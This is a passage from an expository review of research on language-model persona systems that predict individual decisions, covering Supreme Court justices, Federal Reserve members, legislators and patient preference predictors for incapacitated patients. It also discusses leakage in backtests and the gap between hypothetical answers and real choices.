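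The profile therefore had to overcome the models' existing tendency to choose the majority's position. It raised accuracy on dissents from 9.1 to 40.6 percent and lowered accuracy on the Court's opinions from 90.9 to 82.9 percent. Information about the justice thus had a real effect, but the 82.9 percent is little evidence that the models understood the justices in the majority. A test that simply counted votes would have hidden this problem, because a model that has memorized the ruling in a 6–3 case gets six of the nine votes right and misses every dissenter.

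It is less clear whether the profile describes an individual justice or only a political camp. One of the 14 questions, about limited or active government, is close to party politics. The models still gained 10.1 points without that question, but justices who read the Constitution by its original meaning also tend to be conservative, so the other 13 answers can carry much of the same information. Each case also compares two justices who disagreed. Telling apart two justices who usually agree would be harder, and *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the conservative justices vote as a bloc on close cases.

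Forecasts of whole terms score higher, partly because they include cases on which the justices agreed. *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2014) used only data from before each decision and correctly predicted 70.9 percent of votes and 69.7 percent of outcomes over six decades. Stiglitz (2026) fine-tuned a model on 15 years of the Court's records and correctly predicted 74 percent of votes and 82 percent of outcomes for the term that began in October 2024. A simple baseline for outcomes is to predict that the side bringing the appeal will win, which is right about 66 percent of the time or more, according to the newsletter Legalytics.

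*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) gives better evidence that a judge's own record matters. It studied 18,937 French appeal rulings on where a child should live after the parents separate, a question on which French law leaves judges a lot of freedom. Models trained on one judge's past rulings reached F1 scores of up to 92.85 percent, while a model trained on many judges' rulings scored 82.63 percent, despite having 20 to 100 times as many examples. The single-judge models did not carry over to other judges, so they had learned something specific to their own judge. (They were conventional classifiers, and a language model only extracted the facts of each case.) However, 92.85 percent is the score of the best single-judge model, and a judge who nearly always rules the same way is easy to predict. The models also had many of the judge's earlier answers to the same question they were tested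 on, which the woman's family does not have.

### The Federal Reserve

Helm and Dassori (2026), in *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, built persona models of 17 of the 19 members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. A language model condensed speeches, testimony, press conferences and meeting transcripts into 24,333 short statements, each giving a member's position. The base model, GPT-4o mini, received the member's biography and looked up relevant statements for each question.

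Before predicting anything, they checked whether the personas resembled the members, using two tests.

**Identifiability** is whether someone can tell from an answer which persona gave it. All 17 personas answered the same 30 questions, and a simple classifier predicted which persona gave each answer. Random guessing would be right 5.9 percent of the time. The classifier was right 13 percent of the time when the personas had only biographies and 48 percent when they could also look up three statements per question.

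**Detectability** is whether someone can tell a persona's text from the member's own. The researchers showed each persona the first half of a real statement that they had kept out of its data, had it write the rest, and trained a classifier to separate real from generated text. The score is

detectability = 2 × accuracy − 1

so it is 0 when the classifier does no better than a coin flip and 1 when it is always right. The personas averaged 0.23, which means that the classifier was right about 62 percent of the time. Two samples of a member's own statements scored 0.15 against each other, so the personas were close to as good as they could be.

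A good persona should be easy to identify and hard to detect, but the two scores were uncorrelated across the 17 members. This makes sense because identifiability only compares personas with each other, so a crude caricature of each member would be very easy to identify and just as easy to detect. The persona with the least data, 83 statements, was the most identifiable. With 17 members, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed, but a tester can't use one score in place of the other. Neither score measures decisions. Like the imitations of writing in the previous section, a persona could pass both tests and still mispredict the member's votes.

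Helm and Dassori came closest to testing individuals when they ranked the personas of Fed members from hawks, who favour higher rates, to doves, who favour lower rates, and compared this ranking with the members' reputations. The two agreed on the order of about 82 percent of pairs, but averaging each member's past statements, without generating anything, did equally well. Questions about what a member values separated hawks from doves better than questions about timing and tactics.

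To predict rate decisions, before each meeting they put the current inflation, unemployment and interest rates in front of the 30 questions. They placed the answers on the hawk–dove scale, averaged them across members, and used earlier meetings to learn which averages went with a hike, a hold or a cut. The table shows the results for the 32 meetings from 2022 to 2025.

| Method | Meetings predicted correctly | Accuracy |
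|---|---|---|
| Always predict a hold | 15 | 0.47 |
| Ask each persona for its vote | 17 | 0.53 |
| Index from all personas | 22 | 0.69 |
| Index from the chair's persona only | 22 | 0.69 |
| Repeat the last decision | 25 | 0.78 |

Predicting that the Committee will repeat its last decision is more accurate than using the index, but it is wrong whenever the decision changes. The decision changed at seven meetings, and the index predicted two of those correctly. The index never predicted a cut, although the Committee made six.

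These figures measure how well the models predict the Committee as a whole, not its individual members. An index built from the chair's persona alone did exactly as well as one built from all of them, so the results give no evidence that modelling 17 separate people helped. Members also rarely dissent, so even a vote-by-vote score would mostly reward predicting the majority. A test of the individual personas would have to measure whether they predict which members dissent, and when.

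The weak result for direct votes matters for the woman's family because they asked the persona what it would choose. The index worked better because it used dozens of past decisions to interpret the personas' answers. Her family has no such series of her decisions about operations.

### How the answer gets into a backtest

All of these studies are backtests, meaning they have models predict decisions that were already made. A backtest is fair only if the model has no information about the outcome, but such information can reach it in several ways.

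The most direct source of leakage is the base model's training data. A model trained on news from 2023 may know what the Fed did in 2022. GPT-4o mini's training data end in late 2023, and on the meetings after that date, Helm and Dassori's index only matched the accuracy of always predicting a hold. Leakage could explain the drop, but so could the mix of decisions. The Fed's last hike in this period was in July 2023, so the later meetings were all holds or cuts, and an index that never predicts cuts cannot beat "hold" on those. Kreutner and colleagues avoided this leakage for their main model by choosing one whose training data ended before the first vote they tested.

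Removing names is a weaker protection, because a model may still recognize a famous case from its facts. Zheng and colleagues' models leaned towards the Court's answer even when the justices' names were withheld. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2025) tested how much names matter in predicting US House votes. Accuracy was 91.8 percent with real names and bill numbers, 90.8 percent with random numbers in their place, and 90.1 percent when the names of legislators with opposing views were swapped. The models evidently relied little on names, but the profiles still included details such as birthplace and education, and the models could still have recognized the bills from their contents. *Judge AI* (2026) avoided this problem by having a model decide cases prepared for an experiment instead of published ones. A group of human judges had also decided these cases.

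Documents released after a decision can also leak information into the test. The Fed publishes its meeting transcripts about five years late. If a tester files a 2018 transcript under 2018, a persona "predicting" a 2019 decision can read remarks that no outsider could see until years later. Helm and Dassori filed transcripts by release date. When they used the meeting date instead, accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.75, or two more correct predictions across 32 meetings. Li and colleagues' profiles drew on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, after many of the votes, so a page may mention how the legislator voted. Private papers carry the same risk, since people often write about a decision after making it.

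A study can report very high accuracy without ruling out other explanations for it. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75 percent accuracy on Fed decisions, or 15 of the 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024. The system models three general types of member, such as "Academic Balancers", rather than individuals. It also receives the probabilities of a hike or cut implied by market prices, so some of its accuracy may come from the market's forecasts. The researchers argue that their agents reason from current data rather than recall past outcomes, but they don't test this. The system also correctly predicted every 2018 meeting they tried, but those decisions had been public for years.

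| Study | Decisions in the training data | Recognizable cases | Documents from after the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Not excluded | Names withheld, but facts given | Profiles use earlier opinions only |
| Helm and Dassori | Later meetings reported separately | Prompt gives the date | Transcripts filed by release date |
| Helm and colleagues | Some bills older than the model | Members named, bills described | Only Tweets from before the vote |
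| Li and colleagues | Not excluded | Names and bill numbers replaced or swapped | Wikipedia pages newer than many votes |
| Kreutner and colleagues | Main model's data end before the first vote | Members named, speeches anonymized | Speeches from before the vote |
| Hou and colleagues | Argued away, not tested | No attempt to hide the meeting | Economic data from two days before |

The cleanest test is to freeze the model, publish its prediction and wait for the decision. If the weights, prompts and documents are all fixed beforehand, none of them can contain the outcome. Freezing also stops researchers from choosing the best version after seeing the results. Helm and colleagues, for example, tried five settings of their method and reported the most accurate one for each bill, which they acknowledge somewhat overstates the accuracy.

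Some forecasts of this kind are now public. Helm and Dassori maintain a live version of their index. *The Economist* publishes predictions of Supreme Court rulings from an AI tool called SCOTUSbot, which in 2026 forecast that the Trump administration would lose its case on birthright citizenship. The Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings* quotes Justice Sotomayor as saying that such forecasts show the justices are "way too predictable".

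The drawback is that new decisions accumulate slowly. The Fed meets eight times a year, so another 32 decisions take four years, and an accuracy of 0.69 measured on 32 decisions still has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

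## Can a model predict what an incapacitated patient would choose?

A forecast of an official's next vote can be checked against the vote, but the woman with the stroke may never make the choice that her model predicts, because other people have to make it for her. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack decision-making capacity when key decisions have to be made.

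### What a surrogate has to predict

Under substituted judgment, a surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates this standard into a factual question about what the patient would decide in these circumstances if able, and a moral claim that the surrogate should make that decision. A model can help only with the factual question.

Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order for deciding on a patient's behalf. Surrogates first follow any wishes the patient expressed in advance. If there are none, they use substituted judgment, which means inferring the patient's wishes from the patient's values and past choices. If there is nothing to infer from, they act in the patient's best interests. A persona model would be used for substituted judgment.

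Even as a question of fact, what a patient would choose is still ambiguous. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who proposed the P4, discuss a patient who always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. They would give this patient the injected drug, because they want a P4 to find the treatment that fits a person's deeper values rather than the one the person would choose out of fear. But a model trained on the patient's history would probably learn the refusals, so its developers would need some other record to teach it to distinguish the patient's values from the fear.

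### How often relatives are right

The usual figure for surrogates' accuracy is 68 percent. It comes from Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler's *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review of 16 studies. In each study, patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and their surrogates independently predicted the answers. The review covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. Over 90 percent of the scenarios concerned treatment needed to save or sustain the patient's life.

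Accuracy in individual scenarios can be very far from this average. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about patients with cognitive impairment, reports agreement from 33 to 100 percent, with a median of 71 percent. In one of the reviewed studies, with 60 pairs, the relatives' accuracy ranged from 17 percent on one scenario, far below chance, to 97 percent on another.

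The evidence is mixed on whether knowing the patient's wishes makes surrogates more accurate. In the 16 studies, surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint, and discussing treatment beforehand did not help. Several studies found doctors even less accurate than surrogates. However, in one study of 50 pairs in the dementia review, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were clearly more accurate, and in another, listening to the patient talk about values helped.

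Some errors come from the surrogates' own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside, and suggested that differences in how much risk each partner would accept might explain some of the inaccuracy. The woman's daughter might know her mother's values well and still misjudge whether she would choose the operation, because a one-in-ten risk of death seems worse to the daughter than it would to her mother.

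### A rule that ignores the individual

If relatives know something about the patient that strangers don't, they should predict better than a rule that makes the same prediction for every patient in a given situation. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this in 2007. They used surveys of the US public to derive a rule that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise refuses it. Many scenarios gave no percentages, so in those the rule predicted acceptance if the outlook was described positively and refusal if it was described negatively.

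The rule matched 78.5 percent of patients' choices. Surrogates matched 78.4 percent in the same scenarios.

The surrogates scored ten points above their usual 68 percent, although they had not become better at predicting patients' choices. The researchers had left out scenarios that their rule didn't cover, and they suspect that the remaining ones were easier. A predictor's accuracy therefore means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of surrogates and of a rule like this one on the same questions.

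Despite the tie, relatives may know something about the individual patient. Suppose 78 of 100 patients refuse a treatment. A rule that always predicts refusal is right 78 times and misses all 22 who would accept. Relatives who correctly predict 67 of the refusals and 11 of the acceptances are also right 78 times, but they identify half of the patients the rule gets wrong. We can't tell from the published percentages whether relatives do this or only predict what most patients want. The difference matters a great deal to the woman's family, because a rule about most patients would give them the same answer whatever she herself would choose.

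### From population data to a personal model

In *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (2014), Rid and Wendler proposed a more detailed version of the rule, a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey large numbers of people about their background, health, values and experiences, and about what they would want in various medical scenarios. A statistical model would then estimate what a patient with given characteristics would most likely choose. According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler envisaged that the predictor could inform a discussion, set a default that the surrogate may overrule, or set a stronger default that holds unless there is a compelling reason to think the default contradicts the patient's values.

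Many people seem to favour using patient preference predictors. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 percent would want a predictor involved if a car accident left them unable to decide. In a smaller study, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates were in favour, though some of the others worried that hospitals would use predictors to avoid expensive treatment.

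Critics objected that a patient's age, sex or religion is not the patient's own reason for wanting anything. Partly in response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* proposed the P4 in 2024, which would learn from the patient's own records. Patients could also decide hypothetical cases during routine care and say which sources should count for more.

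Nobody had finished testing a fine-tuned P4 when Earp and colleagues wrote in April 2026. They point instead to a prototype that Starke and colleagues built in 2025 with other machine-learning methods. It was up to 70.6 percent accurate, which its developers describe as equal to or better than typical estimates for surrogates. But those estimates come from other scenarios, and the 2007 study shows that the choice of scenarios alone can change surrogates' accuracy by ten points.

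A P4 may learn more from a patient's decisions about hypothetical cases than from ratings of the patient's values. Almost everyone would rate both comfort and a long life as important, but a choice between them shows which one a person would give up. Earp and colleagues mention that one of them, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, is working on a method in which patients choose between options in concrete scenarios.

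### When people come round to the model

Another prototype let people argue with their model, which made it harder to measure how well the model predicted them. Sim, Quek and colleagues built ACPAgent, a persona model based on GPT-4o (*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, 2025). It was designed for advance care planning, in which people set out the care they would want if they could no longer decide. Fifteen people in their forties to sixties gave it their valued activities, their goals of care, and ratings of how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life.

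They then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live while relatives disagreed. For each, they decided whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), read the agent's recommendation and its reasons, and said whether they agreed. Their answers went into the agent's input for the next scenario.

Participants agreed with 65 of the agent's 75 recommendations, or 86.7 percent. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the page of a Singapore project developing a P4, cites this figure as an early result. But in nine of the 65 cases, the participant had chosen the opposite before seeing the agent's advice. The agent matched only 56 of the 75 initial choices, or 74.7 percent. Always giving the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53.

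Sim and colleagues list every decision, so readers can check what the agent was doing. In 57 of the 60 rounds after the first, it recommended whatever the participant had chosen in the previous round. The table compares three ways of predicting those 60 choices.

| Prediction | Correct out of 60 |
|---|---|
| The group's most common answer to the scenario | 41 |
| The participant's answer to the previous scenario | 43 |
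| ACPAgent's recommendation | 44 |

Participants changed their answer from one scenario to the next 17 times, and the agent predicted two of those changes. The agent was given the new scenario and the person's stated goals, but it made very little use of them to predict when the person's choice would change. The Federal Reserve forecasts had the same weakness.

The nine changes of mind also show how a model can spoil its own validation. Suppose a model matches a share *m* of people's first choices, and a share *c* of those it doesn't match come round to its answer. If nobody moves the other way, then

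measured agreement = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*

For ACPAgent, *m* was 56/75 and *c* was 9/19, which gives 86.7 percent agreement. A coin flip with equally persuasive reasons would reach 74 percent. Agreement reflects both prediction and persuasion, and a tester who only asks people whether they agree can't separate the two.

Sim and colleagues recorded people's choices first, which removes most of this effect within a round. It doesn't remove the effect between rounds, because participants had already read one of the agent's arguments by the second scenario. Only their first choice in the first scenario was free of the agent's influence. The agent predicted that choice correctly for 12 of 15 people, the same number as always predicting yes would have.

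In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Kenny Choo, who led the project, warns against treating 86.7 percent as a measure of success. People may have agreed with the system because it captured their values, but they may also have agreed out of politeness or because they trusted a machine. One participant said the agent gave her "words to describe what I'm feeling". Choo worries that people who adopt a model's words may also adopt its position, and then be unable to tell which values were originally theirs.

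If the aim is to predict what people would choose after reflection, a change of mind can still be valid evidence if the agent's reasons helped them reflect. To find out, a tester could show some participants the best case for CPR and others the best case against it. If each group moved towards the case it read, that would be evidence that participants agreed with the agent because it had persuaded them.

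The woman can no longer change her mind in this way, but her family can. If her children read the model's prediction and then remember her as someone who would have taken the risk, their agreement does not independently confirm the prediction. Ballantyne and Style suggest that a P4 could also draft an advance directive for the person it models to edit, an idea Earp and colleagues welcome. This might lead more people to complete a directive, but the finished document would be poor evidence of the P4's accuracy because the P4 wrote the first draft.

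Sharadin (2024), in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, warns more generally that if developers reward a system only for accurate predictions, making people's preferences easier to predict will improve its score as much as understanding them better. Sharadin compares this to video recommendations that draw viewers towards more extreme content. ACPAgent shifted people's preferences even without such a reward.

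### Predicting text and predicting choices

Sharadin's main technical objection is that language models learn to predict text. The argument for P4 is that these models are good at prediction, so they should be able to predict medical preferences if they get the right data. Sharadin replies that climate models are good at prediction too, but no amount of data would enable one to predict whether a patient wants dialysis. The P4 proposal therefore needs evidence that success at predicting text carries over to predicting medical preferences.

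The comparison with the weather is a little unfair, because people state their preferences in text. But Sharadin is right about who has to supply the evidence, and the studies of imitated writing support him. Fine-tuning a model on people's comments made it better at predicting their wording but worse at predicting their positions.

Sharadin also doubts that anyone could settle on one correct way to ask the model. Its output may change with the politeness or punctuation of a question, and fine-tuning can change which phrasings work. If the woman's model answers yes when her son describes the operation and no when the surgeon does, the family has no principled way to decide which answer she would give.

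Earp and colleagues accept that sensitivity to wording is a real problem. They propose testing many phrasings, combining the answers, and training the people who ask the questions. They also note that wording affects human surrogates, which shows that a P4 needn't be perfect to be useful. But averaging over phrasings can only make its answer more stable, and a model can be perfectly stable by always predicting what most people would want, even when the patient would choose differently.

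They cite the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study as evidence that the skill carries over, and say that an accuracy of about 85 percent would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85 percent can't be compared with the surrogates' 68 percent, because the first is a normalized accuracy on survey questions and the second is plain agreement.

Earp and colleagues' strongest reply is that critics should compare a P4 with what patients have now. Many relatives guess wrong, some patients have no relatives, and decades of campaigns have not persuaded most people to write advance directives. They want researchers to build a P4 and test it against surrogates on the same scenarios. They also suggest recording the preferences of people who are about to lose capacity and, where possible, asking them again after they recover. Such tests would bring the evidence closer to the situation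 of incapacitated patients, although they acknowledge that serious illness may change what a person wants.

### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues against using a P4 even if it works as intended. She says it must be accurate and base its answer on the patient's own values, since otherwise it has no advantage over a predictor that uses population data. If the patient's records contain evidence of those values that bears on the decision, the family should read that evidence instead of relying on a P4. Without such evidence, the model can only fill the gap with general patterns. It might, for instance, predict that a patient would refuse life support because people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse it.

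Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain damaged after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice had told a close friend a month earlier that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed and hooked to a machine. A P4 might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but it would leave out who she said this to, when, and how seriously. In another version, her messages contain nothing relevant, and the P4 makes a prediction with the same confidence.

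Marchegiani thinks conflicting evidence is the most realistic case. In Marchegiani's example, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view. Recently she had confided doubts to a friend, while still telling her family what they expected to hear. Fine-tuning would favour the view she had expressed most often. Giving more weight to recent or private messages wouldn't help, because both views appear in her recent private messages.

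Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. A doctor would enter a question, and the system would search the patient's records and quote relevant passages, sorted into those for and against the treatment, with dates and links to the originals. The family and doctors would then decide what the passages meant. She concedes that the retriever would expose more private information than a P4 would, including other people's messages, and that it may leave a family with a list of contradictory quotations. She considers the second point a strength because the contradictions are real.

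This would suit the woman's family if one of her letters discussed a similar operation. It avoids invented answers, and her children could judge whether she was joking. But retrieval also involves interpreting the passages. In Marchegiani's sample output, the remark "My faith is a big part of who I am" appears as evidence that Alice may have wanted continued treatment, and her registration as an organ donor as evidence that she may not have. Neither is about life support. Sorting them this way depends on assumptions about what religious people and organ donors usually want, the kind of general pattern Marchegiani objects to in a P4. The family can still see the passages and reject the assumptions.

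Earp and colleagues' 2026 article appeared a month before Marchegiani's, so it isn't a reply to her, but parts of it bear on her argument. They suggest that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions. For example, it might cite an email in which John told a friend, whose father could not communicate after a stroke, that he himself would never want to live like that. Marchegiani would ask why the family needs the prediction once it has the email. A fine-tuned model could also invent such an email, so the family would have to find the original anyway. The obvious solution is to combine the two proposals in a system that retrieves the passages and then generates a prediction from them.

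Starke and Jox objected that even a fine-tuned model could fall back on the view most common in its original training data. Earp and colleagues reply that developers can control this, for instance through how long they train the model on the patient's data and how much of the model they change. They may be right, but stronger fine-tuning cannot add evidence that is missing from the patient's data.

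### Cases the patient never wrote about

Marchegiani's argument moves too quickly from a record that doesn't state the answer to a model that can only guess. A record can also imply an answer that it never states. Suppose that before her stroke, the woman had decided two hypothetical cases. She preferred three years at home to five in a nursing home, but she preferred eight years in a nursing home to three at home. One way to describe such choices is to give each option a score:

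score = *a* × (years of life) + *b* × (1 if at home, 0 if not)

Her two choices show that *b* ÷ *a* is between 2 and 5, which means living at home is worth more to her than two extra years of life but less than five. If this holds for other cases, she would choose four years at home over five in a nursing home, and nine years in a nursing home over two at home. She never considered either choice, but both predictions come from her own values. We can't tell from the record which she would choose if the nursing home offered three or four extra years.

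Marchegiani could reply that her definition of relevant evidence is broad enough to include these choices, so the family could work out the answer without a model. They could if there were only two choices and two considerations, but most families would need more than a list of quotations to work it out from 20 choices that vary in survival, pain, cost and independence. Whether a model is unnecessary then depends on whether relatives draw the right conclusion from the evidence. The 68 percent average from the 2006 review suggests that they often don't, although those relatives had no retrieved passages to work from.

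There is some direct evidence that a few of a person's choices can predict others. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) studied people's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. A small neural network fitted to 20 of one person's decisions predicted that person's other decisions with 82.4 percent accuracy, or 76.1 percent when people could also remain undecided. Language models given the same 20 decisions in their prompts improved little or not at all, even though the network's accuracy shows that those decisions contained useful information. Much of that accuracy may come from preferences that most people share, since a network fitted to one person's decisions learns those too.

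Cheng, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, obtained better results from prompting. Given some of a patient's choices between two treatments, GPT-4 predicted others with 70.5 percent accuracy. In a separate experiment, accuracy rose from 53 percent with five example choices to 64 percent with ten, then levelled off. It seems clear that the model learned from the examples, but it may have learned what patients in general want rather than what each patient wants. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, an abstract on closely related work, describes 50 synthetic patients derived from real choices about cancer care. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, say that patients' preferences in the earlier data were much alike, and that it was still unclear whether models could predict the choices of individuals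 whose preferences differ. Giving the model another patient's examples and checking whether accuracy falls would help to answer this.

All of this evidence comes from structured choices, where the new case varies the same few features as the old ones. But the woman left letters, and the studies of Facebook posts and online comments found that models inferred little about individuals from ordinary writing. Marchegiani's conclusion is therefore more convincing for a P4 built from letters than for one built from decisions. If none of the letters bears on risk or dependence, her family has no good reason to think that the model's answer is specific to her.

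The woman could have provided better data by deciding 20 cases while she was well, but then she could also have written an advance directive. Mertes, another critic of the P4, makes this objection. Funer and Hempeler add that a directive is morally preferable because it is the patient's own decision, whereas a prediction is only evidence of what the patient would have decided. A directive is the better guide when it covers the situation, but many are too vague or turn out not to apply. Her 20 decisions might help her family with an operation she had never thought about, although the choice about the operation would still be inferred from them.

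## Do people choose under real stakes as they said they would?

If the woman with the stroke had decided 20 hypothetical cases while she was well, she would have had nothing at stake. A model could match all 20 answers and still mispredict her choice about the operation, because people don't always do what they said they would. This may be one reason why persona models that predicted survey answers well failed to predict choices in games played for real money.

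Suppose a model matches a share *m* of people's hypothetical yes-or-no answers, and a share *a* of those answers match what the same people later do. If the two kinds of mismatch are unrelated, then

accuracy on real choices = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *a*)

The second term covers the cases where two errors cancel. If both shares are 80 percent, the model predicts 68 percent of real choices correctly. If the model matches every hypothetical answer, its accuracy is *a*, so the tester needs to know roughly how large *a* is.

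### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a real version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. 192 students each faced two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse got a shock, but the students only learned this afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

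Among students who only read about the mice, 34 percent said they would let the five mice be shocked, but only 16 percent of those who faced live mice did so.

Because different students took part in each version, the experiment can't show how many would have chosen differently from what they said they would do. But if one group had produced both percentages, between 50 and 82 percent of its members would have made the same choice in both versions. Even at 82 percent, a perfect model of the students' hypothetical answers would have predicted their real choices less accurately than a rule that everyone presses the button, which was right 84 percent of the time.

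All the students had rated ten written dilemmas for how appropriate it was to sacrifice one to save several. Students who gave higher ratings were more likely to say they would press the button (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no link). The link with actually pressing it was weaker (1.35) and could easily be due to chance. In the real decision, students who had given higher ratings had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable, and those of them who pressed the button did so faster.

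Hypothetical answers had a clear link to other hypothetical answers but not to behaviour. Evans and Brandt objected that the two links may still not differ in strength, and when they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, accept this but point out that the experiment had less than a 50 percent chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. They still think that hypothetical dilemmas predict behaviour poorly. Many students also doubted that the shock was real. On average, students were 55 percent sure that no shock would come, although leaving out the most sceptical ones did not change the results.

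### Shocks, money and other people

The same group then ran a study with people instead of mice. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports on 794 participants who decided whether to let two people receive a painful shock or give it to a third person instead. This time the shocks were real, and answers to traditional dilemmas did predict what participants chose. The link is described as moderate in the paper, but Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*.

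Participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain out fairly. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second, which is possible even though two thirds of people repeated their choice. If 79 percent of people choose one option in each round, about 67 percent will make the same choice twice even if the two choices are unrelated.

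*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared real and hypothetical choices about harming another person for money. People were more willing to cause harm when the choice was real. As a second study gradually added information about the situation to the hypothetical question, the answers moved closer to what people really did. Part of the gap therefore comes from details that people fail to imagine. The woman's answer to a question about "a risky operation" would probably have predicted her choice less well than her answer to one that described the ward, the recovery and the surgeon's figures.

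Hypothetical answers can also retain some predictive value for years. In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) had 301 people who had answered trolley problems four to five years earlier decide which other participants would lose a one-dollar bonus. Their old answers predicted their new choices. But the study was large enough to detect a link that explained only about 2 percent of the remaining variation, so a statistically significant result may be of little use for predicting one person's choices. About 80 percent of the participants also came from the top and bottom quarters of a personality scale, which can make a link look stronger than it is among people in general. Losing a dollar is also a much milder harm than a shock.

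The effect of this gap on a persona model depends on whether everyone's choices shift in the same way. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, suggest that the live mice may simply have changed how readily people acted. If so, the students most inclined to press the button on paper would also be the most inclined to press it in the laboratory, and a tester could correct the model using a sample of real choices. A similar question arises in economics with hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would pay and what they do pay. If everyone overstates by the same proportion, their answers still show who values the thing most. But if some people overstate a lot and others not at all, no single correction will fix the predictions.

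The experiments with human shocks and bonuses suggest that some individual differences carry over from hypothetical choices to real ones. To measure how much, researchers would need to ask people what they would choose in a situation and later put them in that exact situation. The trolley experiments instead compared real choices with answers to different dilemmas.

### How long treatment preferences last

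In medicine, years can pass between stating a preference and facing the choice. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed 59 studies that followed people's wishes for care at the end of life. In 17 of the 24 studies for which they could calculate stability, more than 70 percent of preferences stayed the same. The studies differed too much in their questions, intervals and definitions to combine into one average. Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, mention research suggesting that "only 70%" of preferences are stable, but in the 2014 review 70 percent is a threshold that most of those 24 studies exceeded.

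Preferences were more stable among hospital patients and seriously ill outpatients than among older adults without a serious illness. They were also more stable among people with more education and people who had planned their care in advance. The woman wrote her letters in good health and left no directive, so her earlier wishes are a weaker guide than most people's.

Preferences to refuse treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it. In a study described by NEJM Clinician, 818 physicians said twice, three years apart, what treatment they would want if brain damage left them unable to speak understandably or recognize people. *End-of-life preferences appear to remain stable as health declines* (Medical Xpress, 2008) reports that most did not change their minds, and that those who wanted aggressive care or had no directive were the most likely to change.

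This pattern doesn't have to mean that people who want treatment are more changeable, because the less common answer can look less stable even when everyone is equally changeable. Suppose 80 of 100 people would normally refuse a treatment and 20 would normally accept it, and everyone has a 10 percent chance of giving the opposite answer on any occasion. On average, 26 people accept the first time, but eight of them would normally refuse. Only 65 percent of the 26 accept again, while 88 percent of those who refused the first time refuse again.

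It is unclear which events change people's minds. Nine of the 24 studies looked at changes in health, and Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between these and changes in preferences. *Stability over time in the preferences of older persons for life-sustaining treatment* followed 85 people in Granada and found that 86 percent had the same preferences after 18 months. A stay in hospital made no difference to whether preferences changed, but developing more illnesses or losing a relative did.

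A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025), is much less reassuring than Auriemma's. It covered 25 studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Hopelessness, distress, a recent hospital stay and misunderstanding the prognosis were each linked to change in at least one study. Murali and colleagues also mention a separate study in which researchers asked terminally ill patients about their will to live every 12 hours and found that it fluctuated with their health and emotions.

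The reviews disagree partly because they count changes differently. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, and some studies interviewed patients as many as seven times. If patients have a 10 percent chance of changing their answer between one interview and the next, 10 percent will have changed at least once after two interviews and 47 percent after seven. In the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional interview, while the study's length made no clear difference. This looks more like wavering than a steady drift away from earlier views, although it rests on only 15 studies.

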